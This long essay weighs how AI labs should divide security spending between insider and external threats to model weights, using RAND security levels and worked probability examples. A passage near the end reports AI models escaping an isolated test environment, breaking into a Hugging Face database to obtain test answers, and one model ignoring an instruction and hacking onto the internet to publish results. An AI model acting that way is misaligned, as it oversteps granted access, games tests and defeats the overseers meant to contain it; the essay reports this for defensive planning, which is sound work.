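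An investigation follows a flag or a report that nobody can explain. Investigators collect logs and camera footage, talk to lawyers, interview people and decide whether to clear the employee, dismiss him or call the police. People do nearly all of this work. Timing matters a great deal, because waiting for better evidence gives the suspect more time to copy material, while acting early may let him get away. Twitter officials confronted Alzabarah on December 2, 2015, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day. OpenAI coordinated Alfozan's dismissal with federal investigators, who arrested him three days before he was due to fly there on a one-way ticket. His lawyers say that his wife had to leave because of immigration rules and that he was about to start parental leave.

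The last step is removing access when someone leaves. Software can close the accounts within minutes if the personnel department reports every departure, including those of contractors. A person should also check what the employee downloaded in the final weeks, because Ding copied his files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Former employees can still ask colleagues for help after their accounts are closed. Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015 and allegedly kept working for the Saudi government by passing its requests to former colleagues. Apple, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, claims that hundreds of its hardware and design secrets left through job candidates and hires. OpenAI denies this and has sued Apple in turn.

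Software can do much of the work of producing lists and flags and closing accounts, and people do the rest. Their work grows with the number of flags, so a program is cheap to start but expensive to make thorough.

### Too few cases to count

Critics of the insider-first order can fairly object that few people besides Ding and Alfozan have been publicly accused of insider theft. In February 2026 a federal grand jury in San Jose returned an *Indictment* (2026) charging Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali with conspiracy and theft of trade secrets in a case involving Google. None of the public charges against these five people concerns the weights of a frontier model.

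The short list of prosecuted insiders is weak evidence that insider theft is rare. Companies may prefer to dismiss thieves quietly, and some thieves are never caught. Those who are prosecuted are probably also clumsier than the average thief. But this doesn't show that the problem is large, since the list would look the same if there were no hidden cases. The rate of attempted theft by insiders could be one in a few hundred employees or one in a hundred thousand, and a program that makes sense at the first rate would be wasteful at the second.

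### False alarms

When thieves are rare, almost every alarm is false, even with a good monitoring tool. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, one of whom is stealing this year, and its software checks everyone weekly. The software has a 90 percent chance of flagging the thief at some point in the year, and each week it wrongly flags 1 percent of honest employees. That produces 4,999 × 0.01 × 52, or about 2,600, false alarms a year and at most one useful alarm about the thief. On average, fewer than one alarm in 2,800 is real.

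At two hours per alarm, the lab spends about 5,200 hours, the work of roughly three full-time analysts. A company with hundreds of people in security can afford that, so the usual complaint that false alarms make monitoring too expensive is overstated, at least at this error rate. False alarms do more harm by wearing down analysts' attention. An analyst who has closed a thousand harmless alarms in a row will be tempted to close the next one quickly, and the thief's alarm will probably look much like the others. The 90 percent detection rate is for the software alone, and the rate for the software and a tired analyst together is lower. Honest employees also learn that the company is watching them, which reduces their trust in it.

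A lab can do much better by monitoring fewer people closely. If only 100 employees can reach the weights and the thief must be one of them, the same software produces about 50 false alarms a year, or one a week, so an analyst can spend a full day on each. Against weight theft, a small program covering a small group is probably worth more than a large program covering everyone, and a lab that doesn't first reduce the number of people with access will pay more for worse monitoring.

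### The careful insider

Monitoring software looks for unusual behavior, so it can miss a careful insider whose theft resembles normal work. According to the indictment, Ding copied material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Alfozan allegedly avoided the network altogether by hiding a recorder in a room. An engineer whose job is to move weights between systems is even harder to catch, because moving weights is normal behavior for her.

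The size of the weights limits how quickly this engineer can steal them without being noticed. At 5 gigabytes a day, copying out a two-terabyte file takes 400 days, and by then the lab may have replaced the model with a better one. At a hundred times that speed it takes four days, but the traffic is much easier to see.

Monitoring works only if the thief can't interfere with it. An administrator who can edit the logs can delete the evidence before an analyst sees it, and more thorough vetting reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. To stop such an administrator, a lab needs a rule that nobody can act alone to change the logs or copy the weights. The same rule would stop a hacker who had stolen the administrator's password.

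## The case for funding controls that stop both first

A lab that funds shared controls first limits what anyone can do with the model weights, whether that person is an engineer or a hacker using the engineer's password. It still patches its servers and vets its staff, but before it expands either effort, it reduces the number of people and machines that can reach the weights and makes copying them slow and hard to hide.

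The main advantage of these controls is that the lab doesn't have to guess which route a thief will take. RAND advises any lab aiming for SL3 to assume that attackers have access or abilities it didn't expect. They may be insiders or hold zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about yet. A lab that accepts this assumption worries less about how a thief gets in and more about how much the thief can take.

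The case for funding these controls first holds only if they work against both insider and external attacks, and several work much better against one than the other. How much a lab should spend on them also depends on whether attackers switch from one route to the other.

### Seven priorities, sorted by route

In the press release for its study, RAND (2024) listed seven measures that frontier labs should prioritize. It did not sort them into insider and external defenses, but most are easy to classify by how they work.

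| Measure | Route it mainly closes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insider threat program | Insider | Vets, monitors and investigates people with granted access |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | Remote | Skilled hackers try to break in; it also tests insider theft if they start with an employee's login |
| Keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems | Both | Leaves fewer places to steal from |
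| Cutting the number of people with access | Both | Leaves fewer people to recruit and fewer accounts to hijack |
| Hardening interfaces against copying | Both | Lets people use the weights without reading them |
| Defense in depth | Both | Puts several independent barriers in front of any thief |
| Confidential computing | Both | Hides the weights even from whoever controls the machine |

Five of RAND's seven priority measures work against both insider and external attacks, which gives some support to the case for shared controls. That support is limited because RAND chose the measures for security as a whole and did not rank them. Its experts also agreed more about which measures a lab needs than about which contribute most to security.

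Defense in depth is mainly a rule for combining other controls. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately, and the lab treats the failure of any one as a failure of the system.

In May 2024 RAND judged that labs had not widely adopted any of the seven and could adopt all of them within a year. The one-year estimate looks optimistic for confidential computing, which RAND described as not yet ready for production. Labs don't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell how much progress they have made since.

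### Keeping the copies few

Ordinary work creates many copies of a model. The training system holds one, researchers make others for experiments, and the servers that answer customers each load the model too, so a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy.

RAND's rules for storing weights get stricter at each security level. At SL2, a lab keeps its weights on servers, never on laptops, and searches its network for copies that break the rules. At SL3, it keeps them in a small number of centrally managed locations, and researchers can no longer make their own copies. The machines that hold the weights or the encryption keys are used for nothing else. At SL4, those machines are physically separate from everything else and have only a few defined connections to the outside.

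If a lab keeps its weights only in central storage, an intruder who gets into a neglected test server finds none there and has to move toward systems that the lab watches closely. An employee can't leave a copy in his own folder and take it home in pieces over the next year. Central storage also makes the other controls possible, because a lab can't restrict access to a copy it doesn't know it has. It does more against intruders than against the engineers who run the central systems, since those engineers already work where the weights are kept.

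The control fails when somebody overlooks a copy. RAND notes that a thief can still get the weights from a less secure copy even if the lab has protected everything else. It cites a 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. In a separate table of controls for model weights, RAND also recommends that developers back up the weights regularly, and each backup is another copy to guard.

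A lab can also plant a fake copy on a server that no employee has a reason to use and set an alarm to go off when anyone opens it. This trap, called a honeypot, works the same way against a dishonest employee and a hacker. RAND includes honeypots at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

### Cutting the number of people with access

RAND's SL3 caps how many people can have each kind of access to the model weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights in a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Permissions expire unless somebody renews them, and no outside company's service has access. The caps don't apply to customers, because they can only send the model text.

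A short list of people with access to the weights leaves a foreign state with fewer people to bribe or threaten. It also means that a hacker who takes over a random employee's laptop will probably get an account that can't access the weights. The lab can also check the people on the list more carefully. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, which means 2,000 screenings a year for 1,000 people and 100 for 50.

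An official access list can understate how many people can gain access. Martin and Mercer observe in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. A lab should therefore also count everyone who could give themselves access, including people who can edit the list, reset a listed person's password or change the code that checks permissions.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the ceilings on how many people may have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab can't secure its weights without cutting that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The ceilings of 100, 50 and 20 are a compromise between informed opinions, and nobody has measured how theft varies with the number of authorized people. The disagreement matters less if researchers can work without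 direct access to the weights.

### Using a model without copying it

Most people who work with a model need its outputs, and few need to read its weights. RAND therefore recommends that authorized users reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and describes several ways to build it.

The strictest control limits people to a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. For everyday use, a person sends text and gets text back. For further training, one function runs an input through the model and returns the final result, and another sends the researcher's correction backward through the model and returns only the signal that arrives at the input. Neither training function returns the weights.

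Small mistakes in such software can defeat it. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight when the user supplies its position. A thief can call this seemingly harmless function repeatedly until he has every weight. Letting researchers supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors in training, is also dangerous because a clever engineer can write one that leaks the weights.

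Some research needs more freedom than reviewed functions allow. RAND's most flexible option is a room with an isolated network, where engineers can run any code on the weights but no electronic device enters or leaves. This option costs more and is harder to extend to many people.

These interfaces give a hijacked account the same powers as its owner. A researcher, or a hacker logged in as one, can query the model but can't download it. To get further, either would have to find a flaw in the interface, so RAND wants its code to be short and to use very little outside software.

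Exceptions are the interface's weak point. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internals, give users full access to the weights. A lab has to rebuild those tools, move the work into an isolated room or let some people bypass the interface, and anyone who bypasses it can copy the weights. An interface also can't stop someone from training another model to imitate the lab's model using its answers, which requires no special access. RAND's partial remedy is to limit how much each login can ask and to look for unusual patterns of questions.

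### Limiting what leaves

RAND's example of an egress limit is a server that accepts any amount of code and data but sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a two-terabyte file would take roughly 570 years to leave. The cap delays an engineer and a hacker equally, because the delay depends only on the amount of data.

A more practical version limits each approved researcher to a gigabyte of output a month. One dishonest researcher would then need about 167 years to take two terabytes. But RAND warns that a thief may not need the whole file, since compressed weights still work fairly well and part of a model may be enough. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. One researcher would need almost 17 years to take 200 gigabytes, but a hacker who controlled 50 accounts could take that much in four months,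 so the lab also needs a cap on total output across all accounts.

At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce that total, for instance through cables that can carry only so much data. An administrator, or a hacker with the administrator's password, can change a software setting but can't use software to make a cable carry more than its hardware allows. RAND suggests a limit of about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, or 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. A thief who used the whole allowance would need two years to take the useful 200 gigabytes.

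Such a cap is hard to apply to systems that serve customers. A server producing 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send out roughly 126 gigabytes of legitimate output a year, which is already over the limit. RAND's protected system can range from one device to a data center, and a cap of that size could not work for a data center that answers millions of people. This probably explains some of the "heated debate" that RAND reports among its experts. Some called output limits an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and harmful. RAND says that setting the right threshold needs more research.

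Egress limits seem best suited to research systems, where people mostly read results and little data leaves. On customer-facing servers, a lab has to rely more on restricted functions and on checks for output that doesn't look like language.

### Keeping the weights hidden during use

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and anyone who fully controls the machine can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the computation inside a sealed part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment.

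RAND describes how this should work for model weights. The sealed area generates an encryption key that never leaves it, and the lab encrypts the weights with that key. The sealed area runs only code that the lab has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the answer, but cannot send out the weights or the key.

A hacker who takes over the server's operating system then gets only encrypted data, as does a dishonest administrator or a technician who pulls out a drive. This control does more than any other on the list to protect against people who run the machines, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step.

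The obstacle in mid-2024 was hardware. RAND considered confidential computing on AI chips immature, and the versions then available did not protect against physical tampering. That judgment is more than two years old and may no longer be right. For SL5, RAND proposed going further and keeping a model's weights permanently inside tamperproof devices that can run and adjust the model but can't output the weights. RAND based the idea on how organizations protect the internet's most important encryption keys, and it knew of no such device for AI at the time.

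Better chips won't remove the need to trust people. People still write, audit and sign the code that runs in the sealed area, and anyone who can get malicious code signed can have the weights sent out.

### Requiring a second person

Multiparty authorization is the main protection against misuse of that power. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The system holds an engineer's change until a second person has read and approved it, and keeps a record of both. Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data center, requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each case and agree on the number of copies beforehand.

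A two-person rule stops both a lone employee who wants to copy the weights and a hacker who has taken over one account. But RAND warns that the rule is worthless if people can get around it. An emergency "force" option or a way to edit the files directly would let one person act alone.

Approvers also get tired and trusting. Someone who has approved a colleague's last hundred requests may barely read the next one. RAND notes that recruiters can hide who they are and what they want, so a thief might not need a dishonest second person. An honest colleague who believes a copy is for a routine test will approve it.

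A hacker with control of two devices could propose a change from one and approve it from the other, perhaps in the middle of the night. At SL4, RAND calls for a delay of at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that other people have time to notice the change and block it. It also calls for sending the monitoring logs over a one-way link to a separate network, where an administrator responsible for an incident can't edit them.

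### What a short list and a second person are worth

A worked example with an invented rate shows how much these two rules might achieve together. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 0.1 percent chance each year of being recruited or having their account taken over, and that what happens to one person does not affect the others.

With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 50 people, it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 percent. If theft requires two of the 50, the lab also subtracts the chance of exactly one case:

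1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 0.12 percent

In this example, the shorter list cuts the risk to about a thirteenth, and the second person cuts the remaining risk to about a fortieth. Neither step requires the lab to know whether the next case will be a bribe or a stolen password.

The weak assumption is that accounts are compromised independently. In a phishing campaign, an attacker sends deceptive messages to many people at once to get them to type their passwords into a fake login page. Suppose all the risk comes from one such campaign, which has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year and fools each person with a probability of 10 percent. Each person's yearly risk is still 0.1 percent. But a campaign would fool about five of the 50 people on average, with a 97 percent chance of fooling at least two. The yearly chance of losing at least two accounts is therefore about 0.97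 percent, eight times the figure under independence. The chance of losing at least one is only slightly higher, at about 1 percent, so requiring a second person hardly helps.

For dishonest employees, the simple calculation probably overstates the risk. Two employees recruited by different thieves in the same year wouldn't know about each other, so each would still need an honest colleague's approval. The two-person rule is therefore likely to be stronger against lone insiders than 0.12 percent suggests, and weaker against a hacker who collects accounts in bulk. A state that deliberately recruited two colleagues would still defeat it.

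A lab can recover much of the lost protection by making the two approvals more independent of each other. RAND requires physical security keys from SL2 on, and a fake login page can't easily capture the proof these keys provide. The 24-hour delay also helps, as does choosing approvers who work on different teams and use different devices.

### Programs on the access list

RAND's ceilings apply to people, but programs handle the weights far more often than people do. Many of these programs have their own logins, called service accounts, which may keep their permissions for years after the engineers who created them have changed jobs. A service account can't be bribed, but a thief who finds its password can use it at any hour without seeming out of place.

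Build tools, which turn engineers' code into running programs, should also be counted. Whoever controls one can add code to everything it produces, including the interface that protects the weights. Software from outside the lab creates the same danger. RAND cites a December 2022 attack on a package that PyTorch, a widely used AI library, relied on. RAND also doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict SL4 review, because they depend on so much other software.

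If 150 programs can reach the weights in addition to the 50 people, and each program and person has the same invented annual risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one case in a year rises from 4.9 percent to about 18 percent. A second human approver does not help against a program that can read the weights without anyone's approval.

AI agents, a newer kind of program on the list, carry out tasks by themselves, running commands, reading files and writing code. Martin and Mercer, like Thiergart, would count an AI system as an insider if it abuses the trust and access an organization has given it. Labs already give agents a lot of work. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code.

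The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 shows why a lab should count AI agents among the threats it defends against. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of internal models running without their usual safety guardrails. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test. The day before announcing this, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Transformer reports that OpenAI withdrew that model, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use.

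Neither incident is known to have involved weights. The Hugging Face test also used models without guardrails that had been asked to hack, so it is weak evidence about how an ordinary coding agent behaves. But the isolated environment was supposed to limit what the models could reach, and it didn't. A list of the permissions a lab has granted its agents may therefore understate their real access.

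Agents that follow instructions exactly can also help both outside attackers and insiders, because they act for whoever controls the account. The researchers from Hacktron reached OpenAI's code through an employee's account that he had connected to a coding agent. Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious employee could hijack a well-behaved model and make it hand over its own weights.

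A careful lab would give each agent its own login, with no permission to read the weights, and would not let an agent serve as one of the two required approvers. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy reviews it, a trick that fools one will probably fool the other, so the two approvals would hardly be independent.

### The people who remain

The most serious objection to shared controls is that they concentrate access, which makes each person who has it a more valuable target. Suppose a lab cuts the number of people who can copy the weights from 1,000 to 50. Attackers then put more effort into each person, whose yearly risk of being compromised rises tenfold, to 1 percent. The chance that at least one of the 50 is compromised in a year is about 39 percent, compared with 63 percent for the original 1,000. Most of the benefit of the shorter list is lost, because the chance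 would have been about 5 percent if the risk per person had not risen. Requiring two people to act together still brings the figure down to about 9 percent, if the cases are independent.

Whether the risk would rise that much is unknown, and depends partly on how easily outsiders can work out who is on the list. RAND recommends that labs at SL4 keep sensitive details of the weight security system secret, and at SL5 it adds physical protection and counterintelligence support for staff who handle sensitive material.

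Administrators gain a different kind of power because they maintain the controls. Whoever runs the approval system or manages the keys might be able to weaken that control from within. Hardware limits reduce this danger, and RAND's physical rules reduce it further. At SL4, no individual or pair can physically reach the protected machines without further approval, and at SL5 nobody can work on them alone. The lab still has to trust the team that installs the hardware.

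Shared controls therefore can't replace an insider program, but they reduce the number of people it has to cover closely. They also reduce the number of entry points that external defenses have to cover. RAND's goal at SL4 is to leave so few ways in that the security team can harden, review and test all of them, often by hand. A lab that starts with shared controls will still need investigators and penetration testers, but it can give them much less to cover.

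### Carrying the weights out

An egress limit applies to network connections, so a thief can avoid it by carrying a drive out of the building. Two terabytes fit on a drive smaller than a phone. Someone who can plug one into the right machine could copy in hours what would take centuries to send under a network cap.

Stopping this takes guards, locks and searches. At SL3, RAND calls for two locked or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders and monthly sweeps for unauthorized devices. At SL4, staff can't bring phones or laptops near the protected machines, and the lab removes USB ports or fills them with epoxy. At SL5, data may leave the isolated network only on media that hold less than a hundredth of the weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month in total.

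A remote attacker can't walk out with a drive, so this gap mostly helps insiders, including anyone an outsider has recruited at the data center. The technicians there may not work for the lab, because many companies rent computing from cloud providers. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet its SL4 rules on isolation. Encryption narrows the gap if the key stays inside the chip, since a stolen drive is then unreadable.

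### Know-how

Most of these controls do little to protect a lab's ideas, which are not stored in one large file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's 2024 study, describes how a lab's methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a screen a visitor happens to see.

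A rival that stole a lab's algorithms could save years of work without taking the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The experts who took part in the study rated recruitment and other human approaches as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability, and included careless talk at conferences and social events among the major risks.

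The study's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means each person sees only the part of the work they need. OpenAI already compartmentalizes some of its most sensitive projects. Compartmentalization is a shared control, because a dishonest researcher and a hacker using her account would both see only her part. But it interferes with research more than locking down a weights file does, since researchers get ideas from one another. At the highest levels, it can include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

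Controls on the weights still protect know-how a little, because a stolen model can reveal some of the methods used to build it. The study also allows for a lab to protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. A lab that worries more about its methods would gain much less from funding weight controls first, and would have to rely more on compartments, vetting, and researchers who know what not to discuss outside work.

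## The case for raising both defenses to the same level

Shared controls don't stop some thefts that only insiders or only outsiders can commit, such as carrying out a drive in a pocket. A lab that has funded these controls must still decide how well to guard against each group. The fourth answer is to guard against both equally well. The lab decides which attackers it must stop, lists every way they could reach the weights, and closes all of them, without trying to predict which one they will use.

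Raising both defenses to the same level doesn't require a lab to know whether the next thief will be an employee or a hacker. The lab can base that level on who might want its model and how much they might spend, which it can partly estimate because it knows roughly what the model can do and what it is worth.

In 2025, Anthropic based its ASL-3 security standard on a list of attackers, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The list includes internal employees as well as criminal hacking groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attempts by these groups. The evaluation scored the company at 10 percent on whether it set quantitative security thresholds. That criticism is fair, because a lab that can't measure its protection against insiders and outsiders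 can't tell whether the two are equal. Including employees on the list also didn't lead to equal treatment, since Anthropic had put off defending against the employees with the best access.

### One benchmark for two kinds of thief

RAND worked out this approach most fully at SL3. It acknowledges that the attackers it groups there are more varied than those at any other level, including famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND puts them together because a robust defense against each takes comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes every measure needed against any of these attackers. The claim about comparable investment rests on expert judgment.

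RAND set its benchmark without forecasting which route an attacker would take. Its experts scored each way of stealing weights from 1 to 5 for how feasible it is for each category of attacker. In a mixed category, such as the one at SL3, each method's score is based on the member who is best at it, so the bribery score comes from the most capable briber and the software-flaw score from the most capable hacker. RAND then placed each countermeasure at the lowest level where the method it blocks scored above 1, and adjusted the results after further talks with experts.

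An SL3 lab in effect prepares for a thief with the hacking skill of a crime syndicate and the inside knowledge of an employee. Few real thieves have both, so the lab pays for some protection it may never need, but it is ready if a hacker recruits an employee. The approach also discards information that would be useful for budgeting, because a theft method that barely counts as feasible adds its countermeasures just as surely as one that nearly always works. The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic protection, so they are of little use for estimating how much the next control would help a lab that already has many.

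### The gap at the second level

RAND gives insider and external defenses equal weight only from SL3 upward, so a lab that climbs the levels in order starts by putting external defenses first. At SL2, RAND's measures for staff mostly keep honest people from making mistakes. They are security training, drills that find and educate people who break the rules, and monitoring software for network access.

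A decent argument for this order is that several insider defenses need groundwork that SL2 supplies. Investigators need logs of who accessed the weights and a small number of places to watch, and an insider program without either could do little.

Some insider defenses need almost no groundwork. Before finishing SL2, a lab can check references, open a confidential reporting line and close departing employees' accounts on the day they leave. Someone who wants equal protection could keep RAND's levels and move these measures down to SL2. That would not stop an engineer with direct access to the weights, but it would shorten the period in which the lab has no defenses against insiders.

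### The 2026 control set

In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* made SL3 more specific by proposing a single set of 262 controls against both organized cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to address 31 highly feasible methods of attack. The 2024 study listed 38 methods and judged eight of them feasible only for attackers above SL3, so the new set seems to cover roughly the other 30.

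RAND designed the controls so that a lab could add them in stages over six to twelve months. That is five to ten controls a week, which is quick for a company that is also hiring and training new models. If the timetable is realistic, though, it matters less which defense a lab funds first, because a lab that can finish both within a year is choosing only which one stays weaker for a few months. That weakness lasts longer if the work slips, or if the lab's next model needs SL4 before SL3 is complete.

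### What SL5 would require years ahead

Equal protection is hardest to achieve at the highest security levels, where labs can't buy much of it at short notice. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, released the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft describes the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only the measures that a lab has to plan years in advance.

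Secure buildings take years. Any system with network access to the protected information, whether in an office or a data center, must sit inside a "red zone" that follows the US government's rules for rooms holding its most sensitive intelligence. These rooms have no wireless devices, no windows unless a safety code requires them, shielding against leaking radio signals, and double doors that control entry. Chips also take years, because the features that protect weights inside a chip must be in the design before the manufacturer finalizes it. The lab must therefore negotiate with the manufacturer long before it buys anything.

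Vetting staff also takes time. Thiergart and colleagues would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, and people at the top two levels would also have interviews. The lab would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At a company of 5,300 people, about Anthropic's size, even rescreening everyone every 18 months would mean more than 3,500 screenings a year.

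Only people at the highest level may enter a red zone alone. Everyone else, including people one level down, needs a continuous escort. Two authorized people must also be present at all times. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for leave. Researchers have to be inside a red zone to use the protected network, so if the escort rule is taken literally, the lab must either clear many of them to the highest level, which undermines the effort to keep that group small, or pay people to accompany them.

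Even then, the insider defense might fall short. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the strongest states, because companies can use only the sources that the law lets private firms consult. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new laws. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, also suggests giving AI companies more access to the government's vetting programs. In the meantime, the SL5 draft relies partly on two-person approval to make up for weak vetting.

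External defense also has unsolved problems at this level. The draft leaves open whether encryption can secure long-distance links between data centers against a state. If it can't, large transfers of weights would have to travel on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites. Nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content hidden in outside data. A lab could pay for everything in the draft and still not know whether it had reached SL5 against insiders or external attackers.

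For a lab that wants the option of SL5, the draft's advice is to first fund whatever takes longest to put in place, whether it protects against insiders or external attackers. In 2026 that means designing buildings, talking to chipmakers and setting up a vetting operation, even though faster patching would probably prevent more theft this year. The lab may end up building a windowless office for a threat that never comes. This approach is easiest to justify for a company that expects its models to automate AI research, the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

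A lab could also apply the highest level of protection, SL5, to only part of its work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed to run finished models at SL5. RAND believes companies can build them now with proven technology. Their software is fixed and their connections are limited, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit everyday research. They also do little to protect a model if the lab also keeps its weights in a less secure system elsewhere.

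### A list without an order

The main practical objection is that a complete list of controls doesn't help a lab choose among them when it can't afford them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full protection against insiders and full protection against remote attackers cost $50 million each, and that $20 million of controls appear on both lists. Buying everything would cost $80 million. A lab with $50 million could pay for full protection against one threat, or it could buy the shared controls and spend $15 million on the remaining controls for each threat, which would cover half of them.

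The equal-protection view favors splitting the money between insider and external defenses, but a half-built defense may provide much less than half the protection of a complete one. A lab might install intrusion detection and have nobody to answer alarms at night, or buy monitoring software and hire no investigators. If most of the benefit comes from the last few purchases, finishing one side would prevent more theft, at least by thieves who can't use the other route. If the cheap basics provide most of the benefit, splitting the money is better. The choice depends on how much each additional control achieves, which the list of controls doesn't show.

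Even RAND, which in 2024 called for comprehensively implementing a broad set of practices, picked out seven measures to prioritize. Rob T. Lee, research chief at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, says that none of the main general AI security standards specifies what a security chief should do first (SANS Institute, 2026). He was promoting the institute's own step-by-step model, and those standards address the use of AI in ordinary companies more than the theft of weights. His complaint still applies here, because a lab that adopts the union needs some other reason to start with one control before another. The first three answers are attempts to supply that reason.

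### Passing the audit

A second objection rests on RAND's warning, in its 2024 study, that an overly prescriptive framework may draw an organization's attention away from its own needs and toward a predefined set of requirements. A set of 262 standardized controls increases that risk. RAND described its own benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and meant them to inform a security team's decisions without replacing them.

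One entry in NIST's catalog, which the SL5 draft reproduces, requires an insider threat program with an incident team drawn from several disciplines. A committee that meets twice a year might satisfy an undemanding auditor as well as a dozen experienced investigators would, but it would cost far less and provide almost none of the benefit. Another entry requires a vestibule with interlocking doors. Each counts as one control, so a lab can't work out its split between insider and external defenses by counting the controls for each.

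Supporters of a common target reply that without one, a lab may not notice its gaps. The network team reports how many servers it has patched and the personnel team reports how many people it has vetted, and nobody can compare the two. With a shared list of controls, a manager can see that the lab has put in place most of those against hackers but only a third of those against insiders, and ask why. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found such a gap in current data center standards, which rarely call for enough protection against signals leaking from equipment unless the data is classified. It advises operators to start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and document where AI hardware needs more.

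A list of security measures helps only if somebody checks that companies carry them out. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Gaps were more common where a regime's requirements, inspections, penalties or leadership were weak. Of the options they considered for AI, government-enforced rules would set the highest standard and probably cost companies the most, while self-regulation would cost the least and leave protection uneven. They propose outside audits for the more demanding options, and also independent penetration testing by the government for government-enforced rules.

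A lab can pass an audit with paperwork more easily than it can pass a test. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the lab's designs and code to test for insider theft as well as break-ins. The lab can give the team an ordinary researcher's login for one exercise and no login for another. If the team reaches the weights in a week with the login but fails after three months without it, the two defenses are not at the same level, however many of the 262 controls the lab has marked complete.

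## Whether attackers switch to the weaker route, and what that does to the split

A gap between insider and external defenses matters more if real attackers would notice it and act on it. Attackers who switch compare the routes and take the one most likely to succeed, so only the weaker defense matters against them, and strengthening the other does not help. Other attackers keep to one route whatever the lab does, because it is the only one they know or can use. Against these attackers, a lab should spend most on defending the route that most of them take.

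### Eight units to spend

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these two answers can be. A thief has an 80 percent chance of success by either route if the lab leaves it undefended. Every 2 units the lab spends on a route halve the thief's chance there, so x units reduce it to 0.8 × (1/2)^(x/2). The lab has 8 units in all, which can stand for money, staff or lost research time, whichever is scarcest.

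Suppose the lab forecasts that attackers will go through an insider 20 percent of the time, whatever it does. If it spends x units on insiders and the rest on remote attackers, the overall chance of theft is:

0.2 × 0.8 × (1/2)^(x/2) + 0.8 × 0.8 × (1/2)^((8 − x)/2)

Each extra unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk on its route, so total risk is lowest when both routes contribute equally. That happens with 2 units on insiders and 6 on remote attackers. With this split, insiders make one in five attacks and succeed 40 percent of the time, while remote attackers make the rest and succeed 10 percent of the time. Each route adds 8 percentage points, for a total of 16 percent, compared with 20 percent under an even split.

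| Units on insiders / remote attackers | Success through an insider | Success by remote attack | Theft if the forecast holds | Theft if the attacker switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 8 | 80% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 / 6 | 40% | 10% | 16% | 40% |
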